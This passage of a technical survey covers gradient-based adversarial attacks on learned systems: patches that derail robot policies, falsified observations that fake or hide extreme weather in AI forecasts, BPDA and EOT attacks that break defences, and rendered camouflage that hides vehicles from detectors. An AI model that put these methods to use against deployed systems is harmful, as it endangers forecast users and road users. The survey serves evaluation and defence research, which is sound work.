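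An attacker who perturbs the input depends on the same products of Jacobians that Metz and colleagues used to tune controllers. They could not train the Ant controller with gradients through all 400 steps, even after an extensive search over settings. Limiting the size of the gradient did not help. Cutting the backward pass into shorter pieces worked, but only for a narrow range of lengths. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no gradients from the simulator, easily outperformed all of these.

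Averaging the loss over many slightly different runs can restore a smooth trend, and Metz and colleagues note that gradient estimates from function values alone can then be less noisy than exact gradients. Such estimates are practical mainly for an attacker who controls few inputs. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) reports that gradients near discontinuities can also be biased in a way that their variance does not reveal. In the simplest case, a step function, the derivative is zero at every sampled point, so the gradient samples have zero variance but miss the jump.

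Developers of simulators sometimes discard part of the derivative for this reason. Shu and colleagues describe DiffFR, a simulator of fluids and rigid bodies. Its full derivative becomes unstable after contact, so its developers kept only the contribution of fluid particles next to the body, although this departs from the true physics. An attacker can also give up accuracy for stability in this way. Chaos hampers an attacker who wants a particular result far in the future more than one who will accept any wrong result, because almost any small error produces a wrong result.

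### An adversarial patch that derails a robot's actions

Flow-matching robot policies generate actions by repeating one step, and they had a reputation for resisting adversarial changes. Such a policy starts from random numbers A and refines them into a short sequence of movements. At each step a network takes in the current A and an observation o, which contains camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint state. The network returns a velocity, and the program moves A a little in that direction:

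A ← A + (1/K) · v(A, o).

The policy π₀, which Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, attacked, takes K = 10 such steps.

Tae and Lee tested how an error travels along this path by placing an adversarial patch in the camera image during a single step and using the clean image for the others. An error from an early step first shrank, then grew about threefold over the remaining steps. The patch disturbed the velocity most at the third or fourth step, but errors that began there did not grow more than others afterwards.

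The full attack used a 32 by 32 pixel patch, placed over the gripper in the image from the robot's wrist camera and covering about 2% of that image. The patch was optimised with 500 steps of PGD to change the velocity at the first denoising step as much as possible. It then stayed the same for every task, and the policy received it at all ten denoising steps. The test used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with 100 attempts in each of four groups of tasks. The patch cut success rates by an average of 99.8% relative to performance without a patch, while a random patch of the same size cut them by 3.7%. The newer policy π₀.₅ needed a 64 by 64 pixel patch, which cut its success rate by 99.3%.

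Differentiating through the whole program worked worse here than targeting its early steps, though it is usually the better strategy for an attacker. A patch optimised through all ten steps to change the final action reduced success by only 13.2%, while patches targeting the velocities at the first three or five steps reduced it by 77.5% and 79.7%. Tae and Lee traced this to conflicting gradients. The change to the patch that most disturbed the first step tended to reduce the disturbance at the last, so the gradients from different steps partly cancelled when added. Removing the conflicting parts restored a success rate of 100% for attacks on the first five steps, but raised it only from 14.9% to 30.9% for attacks on all ten.

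On the same observations, the patch moved π₀'s actions by only 8.5% of the largest possible deviation on average. In five recorded tasks, however, the gripper closed after about four control steps on average instead of about 46, long before the arm reached the object, and this early error spoiled the rest of the task. Doubling the allowed change to the patch from 0.05 to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the share of tasks that the attack caused to fail from at most 8.2% to 97%.

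JPEG compression, which rounds image data, gave some protection. At quality settings of about 50 to 60 or lower, it cut the attack's success rate to between 0 and 12% in three of the four groups. In the group with the longest tasks, the rate stayed between 16% and 21% even under the strongest compression. Attackers can weaken this protection by preparing for it. When Tae and Lee optimised the patch with compression included, its success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. The patches transferred poorly between the two policies. A π₀ patch of the larger size reduced π₀.₅'s success by only 8.9%, so a real attacker would probably need the gradients of the policy in use.

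### False observations in weather forecasts

AI weather models also repeat a single learned step. GraphCast takes two global weather states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that small errors in GraphCast first decay and then grow exponentially. In Pangu-Weather, another AI model, small errors double about once a day, much as they do in physics-based models.

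GraphCast's gradients remain useful despite this growth. The same study used them to adjust the initial state and obtained forecasts with statistically significant skill up to 33 days ahead. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) computes gradients over windows of up to 32 days, or 128 steps, with a small version of the model. Both studies used gradients to investigate predictability, but an attacker could use the same kind of optimisation to seek a false forecast, so a large number of steps does not by itself protect the model.

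Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, which hardly reacts to random noise in its initial state. They searched for a change to that state that would make the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather predicted for 120 hours ahead. They largely succeeded when they could alter all 20 weather variables everywhere. When they restricted the attack to a single variable, the gradients exploded, and they had to limit the gradients' size for the search to converge.

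Changing only the temperature near the ground still worked well. Changing it only over South America worked less well, and the forecast there did not fully match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information between neighbouring places, which dilutes a local error over time.

They also report that their changes were smaller than the random noise the model tolerates. The total length of the changes was 0.565 times that of the noise for the temperature attack and 0.105 times for the regional one. This comparison makes the attacks seem subtler than they were, because the noise was spread over all 20 variables and the whole globe, while the attacks were concentrated on a fraction of the values. Per altered value, the changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise in the temperature attack and about twice as large in the regional one. A fairer test would compare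 each attack with random noise of the same strength in the same places.

A more detailed study, *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025), targeted Google's GenCast, which produces each 12-hour step of a forecast by removing noise from a random starting state in 40 stages. In the study, the attacker knows the model and controls one of roughly 100 weather satellites. Forecasters combine satellite data with other measurements and an earlier forecast to estimate the current weather on a global grid. The attack adds small errors to this grid at two consecutive times. Their standard deviation could not exceed 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the normal discrepancy between a short forecast and the later estimate.

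Differentiating through all 40 stages of every time step would take too much computation, so Imgrund and colleagues replaced them with two stages per time step, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, and drew new levels for each of the attack's 50 iterations. With the simpler approximation used to train GenCast, the attack had only 59% as much effect on wind, 72% as much on temperature and 34% as much on rain.

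They chose 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, picked a random time in 2022 for each, and altered the data two days earlier. At the full budget, the average effects at the target were:

| Forecast variable | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Wind speed, averaged over 12 hours | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | 221 mm |

The wind figure corresponds to a hurricane. The attack needed a budget of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain, to push a forecast past the threshold for extreme weather. Ordinary error growth can hardly explain effects this large, since an error that doubles daily only quadruples in two days. The number of inputs is a more likely explanation, because the attack coordinates tiny changes across two weather states, each with more than five million values.

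The attack could also hide real events. In a forecast of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, it removed the rain from the target region, and the intermediate forecasts showed a plausible storm that weakened over the sea. In a forecast of the European heat wave of 2006, the effect spread well beyond the target region and left unnaturally mild temperatures around the North Sea.

Statistical tests would rarely expose the changes. Imgrund and colleagues made the unrealistic assumption that the defender knows exactly how much noise is normal, and set each attack to the strength needed for an extreme forecast. Even with that advantage, the test detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. Forecasters could check every extreme AI forecast against a physics-based model, but an attack that hid a storm would never trigger the check because the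 forecast would not be extreme. The researchers did not test adversarial training, which they expect to be too expensive for models of this size or to make them less accurate.

The experiment leaves out part of the real forecasting process, because it altered the finished grid, whereas a satellite operator controls only the measurements that go into it. Forecasters also issue new predictions at every time step, so an attacker would have to keep up the manipulation until people acted on the false forecast. The attack would be far harder without the model's parameters, because the attacker would have to rely on trial queries, and even 1,000 of them would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

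## Attacking parts that hide or lack gradients

The attacks described so far follow the derivative of the whole program. They stall if one component returns a derivative of zero, a different derivative on every run, or none at all. Some components, such as rounding or JPEG compression, behave like this by nature. Others are defences placed in front of a classifier. In both cases the attack may fail because of gradient masking, not because the program is robust.

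### How a gradient becomes useless

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil the attacker's gradient.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding, for instance, has a derivative of zero except at its jumps, where it has none. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this problem in networks that store their numbers at low precision to run on small devices. Gradients through such a network vanish or become erratic, but an attacker can craft an input on a full-precision copy and use it against the low-precision network.

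Stochastic gradients come from components that make random choices, such as resizing an image by a random amount. The gradient differs from run to run, so a change to the input that works on one run may fail on the next.

Long loops, such as those in simulators, cause vanishing and exploding gradients. Defences that clean an image by refining it hundreds of times can have the same problem.

Some test results are strong signs of masking because a properly working attack would not produce them. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should not do worse. Many small steps should work better than one large step. A larger budget should make an attack more successful, and an unlimited one should make it succeed against every classifier, since the attacker can replace the whole image. If 100,000 random changes include a damaging one that the gradient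 attack missed, the gradient attack is not working properly. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case.

### A substitute derivative for the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. It changes only the backward pass:

1. Run the real program forward, including the component that has no useful derivative.
2. Start the backward pass from the output as usual.
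3. At the troublesome component, use the derivative of a smooth substitute that behaves similarly.
4. Continue to the input, change it by a small step, and return to step 1.

Many defences put a cleaning component g in front of a classifier f, where g(x) looks much like x. The simplest substitute for g is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The attacker computes the gradient of f at the point g(x) and uses it as an approximate gradient of f(g(x)) at x.

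Suppose the three-stage program from the earlier examples first rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.05. At (0.5, 0.2) the true gradient is now (0, 0), so PGD does not move. When the identity substitutes for the rounding in the gradient calculation, the gradient is again (10.6, −7.1). A step of 0.02 gives (0.52, 0.18), which rounds back to (0.5, 0.2), so y stays at 1.27. The next step gives (0.54, 0.16), which rounds to (0.55, 0.15), and y jumps to 5.63.

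The forward pass has to use the real component. If it skips the rounding, the search finds an output of 25 at (0.56, 0.14), but the real program rounds that point to (0.55, 0.15) and returns 5.63. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack either failed completely or became many times weaker.

The identity function is a poor substitute for a component that changes the form of its input. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sharp threshold with a ramp, which has a usable slope. An earlier attack had reduced the accuracy of a network defended only by this encoding to 50%. Their attack reduced it to 1% with half the perturbation budget.

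Using the identity in place of g can give the wrong derivative even when g(x) looks like x. If g removes most small changes to x, the identity nearly matches g's values but preserves the changes that g removes. Diffusion purification, described below, is such a component.

### Averaging over random choices

Against a random component, the attacker can aim for a change that works on average. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

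∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))].

The attacker estimates the right-hand side by running the program several times at each step and averaging the results. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and attackers often combine it with BPDA.

An evaluation that uses too few runs can make a random defence look stronger than it is. Suppose the true average derivative for one pixel is 1, but the derivatives from single runs follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 5. One run gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 10 runs reduces this to 26%, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 2%.

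Averaging removes random error but not a constant error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that exploits this by altering the scores a black-box attacker sees so that they consistently point in a misleading direction. It held up better than two earlier defences of the same kind under two adaptive attacks, one of them EOT. The defence doesn't help against an attacker who has the model itself, because that attacker doesn't need the scores.

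### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine came with evidence of robustness against white-box attackers but no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

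| Defence | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG and quilting (best result) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |

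The rows use different image collections and budgets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Thermometer encoding made the model less robust, since adversarial training without it kept about 47% accuracy at the same budget. The original results contained a warning sign. Attacks crafted on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

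The random resizing paper considered a broader attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT was enough to break the defense. The PixelDefend paper ruled out attacks on the whole program because its long loop made gradients vanish, but BPDA approximated the gradient instead of computing it through the loop.

Defense-GAN, which was only partially defeated, replaces each image of a digit with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels, so every image they tried was one the defence should leave unchanged. They found images that fooled the classifier and would defeat a perfect version of the defence. The real version only approximates the nearest image, so it altered the images they had found. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

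Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and its reported figures remained valid. The others failed because their designers had not tested them with properly adaptive attacks. Slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

The same mistake has recurred since. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues later repeated the exercise on thirteen more defences with the same outcome. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found it in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training images. Attacks with simple modifications recovered substantially more private information than the fixed attacks in the original tests.

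### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Diffusion purification uses such a model to clean an image before classification. It first mixes the image x with random noise z,

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image survives. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's change while leaving the main shapes visible. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defence isn't tied to one kind of attack.

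Supporters of diffusion-based purification argued that the diffusion model would pull any input back towards natural images, where the classifier is reliable. DiffPure, the best-known version, reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues reached about 44%.

Computing an exact gradient through hundreds of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. The DiffPure paper approximated it with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time and needs little memory. Later attackers used checkpointing, which should give the exact gradient. It stores only the image at each step and recomputes the other intermediate values during the backward pass.

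Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, found errors in the existing implementations:

- Attackers averaged over too few random runs, since they processed them one at a time. DiffBreak runs them in parallel and can use up to 128.
- A widely used software library rounds the time values, so the backward pass could evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass.
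- Some code drew new random noise for the backward pass. This does little harm in plain purification but can distort the gradient in versions whose calculations depend on the noise.
- Guided purifiers compare the image at each step with the original input. Existing code left out the part of the gradient that runs through this comparison.
- One earlier attack, DiffHammer, contained a faulty version of a known approximation.

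The guidance error had the largest effect. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the faulty code left out the gradient along the only path from input to output. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. With the missing gradient restored and a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies of each image, it was 25.78%.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the failure. The diffusion model is itself a network with weaknesses, and a correct gradient passes through it. The attacker can therefore find a change that makes the purifier produce a misleading image, so the change doesn't have to survive the cleaning. The attacker controls how the model behaves on this input without altering its weights.

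### Accuracy before and after the corrections

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also used checkpointing. Their method saves each intermediate image and its noise outside the graphics card's memory. During the backward pass, it reloads one image at a time, reruns that denoising step, computes its derivative and multiplies it into the running gradient. Memory use on the card stays constant regardless of the number of steps, but running time roughly doubles. In their test on a related purifier, the standard method ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while MEFA handled 1,500.

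The corrected figures for DiffPure are much lower than the earlier ones:

| Images | Counted as correct if | Earlier figure | Corrected figure | Correction by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one cleaned copy is right | 70.64% | 45.69% | Du and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | one cleaned copy is right | 62.11% | 48.05% | Kassis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | all ten cleaned copies are right | 36.91% | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
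| ImageNet | one cleaned copy is right | 40.93% | 24% | Du and colleagues |

The scoring rule matters because the purifier is random. Suppose each cleaned copy of an attacked image has a 10% chance of getting the wrong label. A test with one copy will usually count the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. A majority vote among many copies would nearly always be right. The appropriate rule depends on the service, since a login system may block someone after ten attempts, whereas a spammer can keep trying.

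The two groups' results are close when the defence combines several copies. Kassis and colleagues measured 39.45% with a majority vote among ten copies, and Du and colleagues measured 42.75% with 50, on a different classifier and different test images. The defence therefore does protect the classifier, but no better than early adversarial training did.

BPDA performs badly here. Using the identity function in place of the purifier, it left DiffPure with 86.08% accuracy in the test with 50 copies, about twice the accuracy left by the exact gradient. Du and colleagues found an even larger gap in a purifier based on an energy function, which assigns low values to natural-looking images. Its designers had reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA. On a version with smoother internal functions, accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack using the exact gradient.

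Kassis and colleagues went further with an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so the added noise does not easily hide them. Against a majority vote, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to between 0% and 3.13%. The attack is constrained by a measure of visible similarity rather than a fixed limit per pixel, so the result shows a weakness outside the usual budget and does not replace the figures above.

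Papers since then have tested defences with uneven rigour, so readers can't safely rank these defences by their published accuracy. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 steps of PGD and 20 random runs per step. *NADD* (2026) uses a shortened denoising process for the backward pass because the full one takes too many computing resources, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) compares purifiers under BPDA.

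Newer purifiers often run an optimiser on the image instead of a fixed series of denoising steps. Each update contains a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient too. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report in *TARO* that attacks which skip this second derivative can severely overstate the robustness of such purifiers.

### Two defences tested against adaptive attacks

Some recent defences came with adaptive tests from the start. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT: Divergent Response in Filtered Transformations*, place a bank of four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and choose among them at random. (The defence has no connection with the attack on robot policies of the same name.) The filters are differentiable, and each changes the image only slightly. Training keeps the classifier's answers the same whichever filter it uses, while making the filters' gradients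 disagree. For two filters with gradients g₁ and g₂, the measure of agreement is

Γ = (g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖))²,

which is 1 if the gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. When Γ is small, a change that works through one filter should do little through another, and averaging the gradients gives the attacker a weak signal.

Guesmi and Shafique tested the filters on ImageNet with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, using PGD and AutoAttack, each combined with either EOT alone or BPDA plus EOT. A ResNet classifier's accuracy fell from 84.66% without an attack to 53.78% under PGD with EOT and 50.12% under AutoAttack with EOT. Adding BPDA weakened the attacks, leaving accuracy at 60.19% and 58.73%, respectively. This is expected for a differentiable defence, since the exact gradient should guide the attack better. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell to 0% under the same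 kind of test. When the filters were trained without the terms that separate the gradients, accuracy under PGD was only 3.70%.

That last figure is also a reason for caution, because nearly all the protection comes from making gradients disagree, and a search that depends less on gradients might get around it. Square Attack needs no gradients, but its separate results come from an attacker who did not know about the filters. Guesmi and Shafique did check for masking by comparing gradients with measured slopes in random directions, and found a median difference of about 0.005. But the median gradient length was 1.67, so for an image with 150,528 values, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The difference is as large as the slope itself, so this check doesn't rule masking out.

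*LOGIC-DIFF* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) protects forecasts made from sensor data, such as traffic and air quality in Los Angeles. Engineers or software first write rules for how the readings normally behave over time. For example, a rule might be that when traffic reaches a certain level at one sensor, it must reach a given level at the next within an hour. The defence moves the incoming readings to the nearest values that satisfy the rules, then blends these with the output of a small diffusion model. It does the same to the forecast.

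The step that enforces the rules has no useful derivative everywhere, so An and colleagues used BPDA for it in their gradient attacks. They also tried an attack that repeatedly moves its own input back to values the rules allow, BPDA with gradients averaged over 20 random runs, and Square Attack with up to 1,000 proposed changes. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Attack | No defence | Best adversarial training | LogiC-Diff |
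|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-aware PGD | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.201 |
| BPDA with EOT | 0.355 | 0.282 | 0.238 |
| Square Attack, 1,000 proposals | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.183 |

Without an attack, LogiC-Diff's error was 0.155, nearly the same as the undefended model's. The gradient-free search did less damage than the gradient attacks, so one common sign of gradient masking is absent. LogiC-Diff's advantage was larger against crude faults. When an attacker replaced the latest readings with earlier genuine ones, its error was 0.207, compared with 0.438 for the best alternative.

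It is less clear which part of the system is responsible for the improvement. For defences that only enforce the rules, the paper's text gives errors of about 0.32 under PGD, while its table gives 0.22 to 0.28. In the table, forcing LogiC-Diff's final forecast to obey the rules also lowers its error from 0.197 to 0.173. Wrong or contradictory rules noticeably worsen the forecasts, more than missing rules do.

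### Attackers who know only the last model

To use BPDA, an attacker needs a substitute for every component that lacks a useful derivative. To use EOT, the attacker needs to know roughly what a random component does. Someone attacking a commercial service may have neither. Collado and Stangl (2024), in *Keep on Swimming*, consider a pipeline of two models in which the attacker can compute gradients only for the second. The attacker can query the first but can't build a copy of it.

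Their test system reads the amount on a photographed cheque. The first model finds the handwritten number and cuts it out, and the second turns the cut-out into text. An attacker can easily alter a cut-out so that the second model misreads it. But once this altered piece is back in the full photograph, the first model may cut along slightly different lines, and the attack stops working. The method adapts to this as it goes:

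1. Run the photograph through the first model and keep the cut-out.
2. Take several gradient steps on the cut-out to make the second model read the desired amount.
3. Paste the altered cut-out back into the photograph.
4. Run the whole photograph through the system. Stop if the system reads the desired amount.
5. If the first model still cuts in the same place, continue from step 2. If the cut has moved, take the new cut-out, which contains the changes made so far, and continue from step 2 with that.

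The obvious alternative is EOT, in which the attacker guesses at ten random cuts and averages their gradients. Collado and Stangl compared both with a simple attack that pastes the altered piece back once:

| Method | Success | Mean squared change to the image | Time per cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste back once | 5% | 0.39 | 50 s |
| Average over random cuts | 25% | 0.53 | 375 s |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% | 0.48 | 85 s |

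Querying the first model to find where it crops gave better results than guessing, and took less time. But the test covered only 20 cheques, so the 80% success rate represents 16 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. The attacker also had the exact image-reading part of the second model rather than an imitation. The method also requires that the first model's output can be put back into the original input, which is possible with a cropped image but not with a list of objects.

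Later work makes other assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) considers attackers who know the early stages of a detector, such as its list of known malicious patterns, but not the later ones. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) tested existing text attacks on systems that check claims with several language models in sequence. At most 3.90% of the altered texts got past these systems, because the attacks were built for single models and don't account for how the stages interact.

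*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products. As in the cheque example, the attacker knew the later model but not the component in front of it, which here was a purifier. The attacker visibly altered one product photo, changing pixel values by up to 64 on the 0–255 scale, and designed the change to survive compression and resizing. With a diffusion purifier that works at the page's full resolution, the agent still chose correctly on 85% of 60 attacked pages. With simple measures such as JPEG compression, it chose correctly on at most 40%, counting only measures that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did.

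Such results can change considerably when the attacker knows the first component. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack on agents in which JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimising through the compression raised it to 53.3%. The attacker behind the 85% figure never consults the purifier, whereas Collado and Stangl's attacker checks the first model's output every few steps. The purifier would probably protect fewer pages against an attacker who could check its output in this way.

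## Attacks through renderers and camera processing

The image attacks described so far change pixel values directly. An attacker at the roadside usually can't do that to a car's camera, but can repaint an object, reshape it or light it differently. To compute such an attack, they need the derivatives of a detector's loss with respect to the paint, shape or lighting, which requires differentiating through the formation of the image.

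### From pixel budgets to physical budgets

A differentiable renderer supplies these derivatives. Let p stand for the scene's parameters, such as the colours of a texture, the positions of surface points or the brightness of lamps. The renderer computes an image I from p, and the detector computes a loss C from I. By the chain rule,

∂C/∂p = (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂p).

An attacker can multiply the pixel gradient that an ordinary attack uses by the renderer's Jacobian, which has one column for each scene parameter. The product gives the effect of each parameter on the loss, so the attacker can run FGSM or PGD on the parameters instead of the pixels.

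Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built an early attack of this kind in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. Their renderer assumes matt surfaces, distant lights and no light bouncing between objects. These simplifications make it fast, and an attack usually takes a few seconds. They described the lighting with 147 numbers, 49 for each colour, which can represent only smooth patterns of light. To attack a shape, they moved the corners of the small triangles that make up its surface, which tilts the triangles and changes their shading. One change of lighting made a classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt.

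The budget in such an attack limits how much physical properties can change. In one test, Liu and colleagues allowed each lighting parameter to change by at most 0.1, and each surface point to move by at most 0.002 along each axis. The brightness of a matt wall is its reflectance times the light that falls on it. If the reflectance is 0.5 and the light rises from 1.0 to 1.1, every pixel of the wall rises from 0.50 to 0.55, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. This ordinary change exceeds a pixel budget of 8, which still permits speckled patterns that no lamp could produce.

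A physical budget also leaves the attacker fewer numbers to adjust, here 147 instead of the 150,528 pixel values of a typical image. When Liu and colleagues allowed only changes that sun and sky could cause, three parameters remained. They still found attacks, but finding them was harder.

A physical attack has to work from more than one direction. The attacker can add up the gradients from several camera views, much as EOT averages over random transformations. When Liu and colleagues optimised lighting for one view, it fooled the classifier from 29.4% of unseen views. Lighting optimised for five views fooled it from 64.2%. Altered shapes fooled it from only 0.6% of unseen views when optimised for one view and 3.6% when optimised for five.

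As a defence, they added 100 rendered images with adversarial lighting to the training data of a small classifier, then tested it on 500 real photographs of oranges lit with patterns from a projector. Accuracy rose from 4.6% to 65.8%, and accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 77%. Training on rendered images with random lighting instead raised accuracy to 40.4%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the attack. The test covered only oranges and did not include a new attack on the retrained classifier.

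Later research concentrated on textures. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 28 works on differentiable rendering and adversarial attacks, and classes 24 of them as attacks. Fifteen works changed textures, seven changed shapes, five changed an object's pose, two changed the lighting and one changed the camera's settings. One of the rarer methods adds simulated rain or snow whose movement misleads programs that estimate motion. Another study found that a well-known classifier mislabelled objects in 97% of possible poses, although it recognised them in their usual ones. The survey lists exposure, focus and lens distortion among the neglected subjects and calls for work on defences.

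### The UNDREAM loop

Differentiable renderers generally lack moving people, traffic and complex weather. Driving simulators such as CARLA have them, but they run on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine that produces realistic images without providing gradients. Researchers often worked around this by placing a plain green rectangle in the simulated scene and pasting the adversarial pattern over it in the finished image, so the scene's shadows and lighting had no effect on the pattern. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, point out that such patterns often look different and lose much of their effect once they are placed inside the simulator.

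Their program, UNDREAM, connects Unreal Engine to the differentiable renderer Mitsuba. It first copies the positions of the camera and the object from each frame into Mitsuba, converting between the two programs' different axes, units and rotations. It then repeats these steps:

1. Unreal Engine renders the frames with the current texture on the object.
2. The detector processes the frames, and UNDREAM computes the loss.
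3. A backward pass through the detector gives the gradient at the pixels.
4. Mitsuba carries this gradient from the pixels to the texture.
5. An attack such as PGD updates the texture.
6. UNDREAM puts the new texture on the object in Unreal Engine and returns to step 1.

As in BPDA, only the backward pass uses a substitute, so the gradient is only as good as the match between the two renderers.

Phute and colleagues tested the loop on DETR, a widely used object detector. With unbounded changes, which let the attack give any part of the texture any colour, classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5%. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses objects, reports false ones or misplaces its boxes. mAP fell from 100% to 14.3% under PGD and to 6.9% under Auto-PGD.

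Classification accuracy was 23.8% under PGD with a budget of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two accuracy figures equal 2/21 and 5/21, so the test may have covered very few images. The results show that the loop works, but they are weak evidence about subtle patterns.

The attack changed only the parts of the texture visible to the camera, because the loss doesn't depend on the hidden parts and their gradient is zero. If the camera later moves around the object, it will capture surfaces that the attack didn't change.

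### ALLUDE and the conditions for success

In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (July 2026) used a successor to UNDREAM to test how much such attacks depend on circumstances. The successor offers ten objects, nine weather and lighting conditions, five camera paths, four attack algorithms and three detectors, which makes 5,400 configurations. The team ran 100 of these, chosen so that each factor's options appeared about equally often.

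In 14 of the 100 cases, the detector missed the object even without an attack, so the researchers treated the result as indeterminate. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the mAP below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the remaining 86 cases, 40 attacks (46.5%) succeeded. The attack budget was 128 on the 0–255 scale, far more than the usual 4 or 8 for attacks on pixels.

Success depended most on the type of object. The attack hid traffic lights in all 8 scored cases and buses in 8 of 10, but cars in 4 of 8, stop signs in 3 of 10, pedestrians in 1 of 10 and fire hydrants in none of 10. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mainly by their outline, which paint doesn't change. The attack could also alter only the pedestrians' clothing, which may have contributed to that result.

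The camera path had the second-largest effect on the success rate, which was 78% for a fixed elevated camera, 65% for a close orbit around the object, 45% for a wide orbit, 41% for a fixed camera in front and 20% for a flyover. The remaining factors had no statistically significant effect, although a sample of 86 would reveal only large differences.

The weather result needs careful interpretation because the researchers optimised each attack for the same weather in which they scored it, and a pattern painted on a car can't change with the weather. They therefore also tested fixed textures on a simulated Audi, including three published camouflage patterns, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA. The table gives the DETR detector's mAP for the car, where lower values mean a stronger attack. The first four columns are for a fixed elevated camera, and the last three are for a moving camera at clear noon.

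| Texture | Clear noon | Night | Heavy rain | Light fog | Wide orbit | Close orbit | Flyover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
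| ALLUDE's own | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

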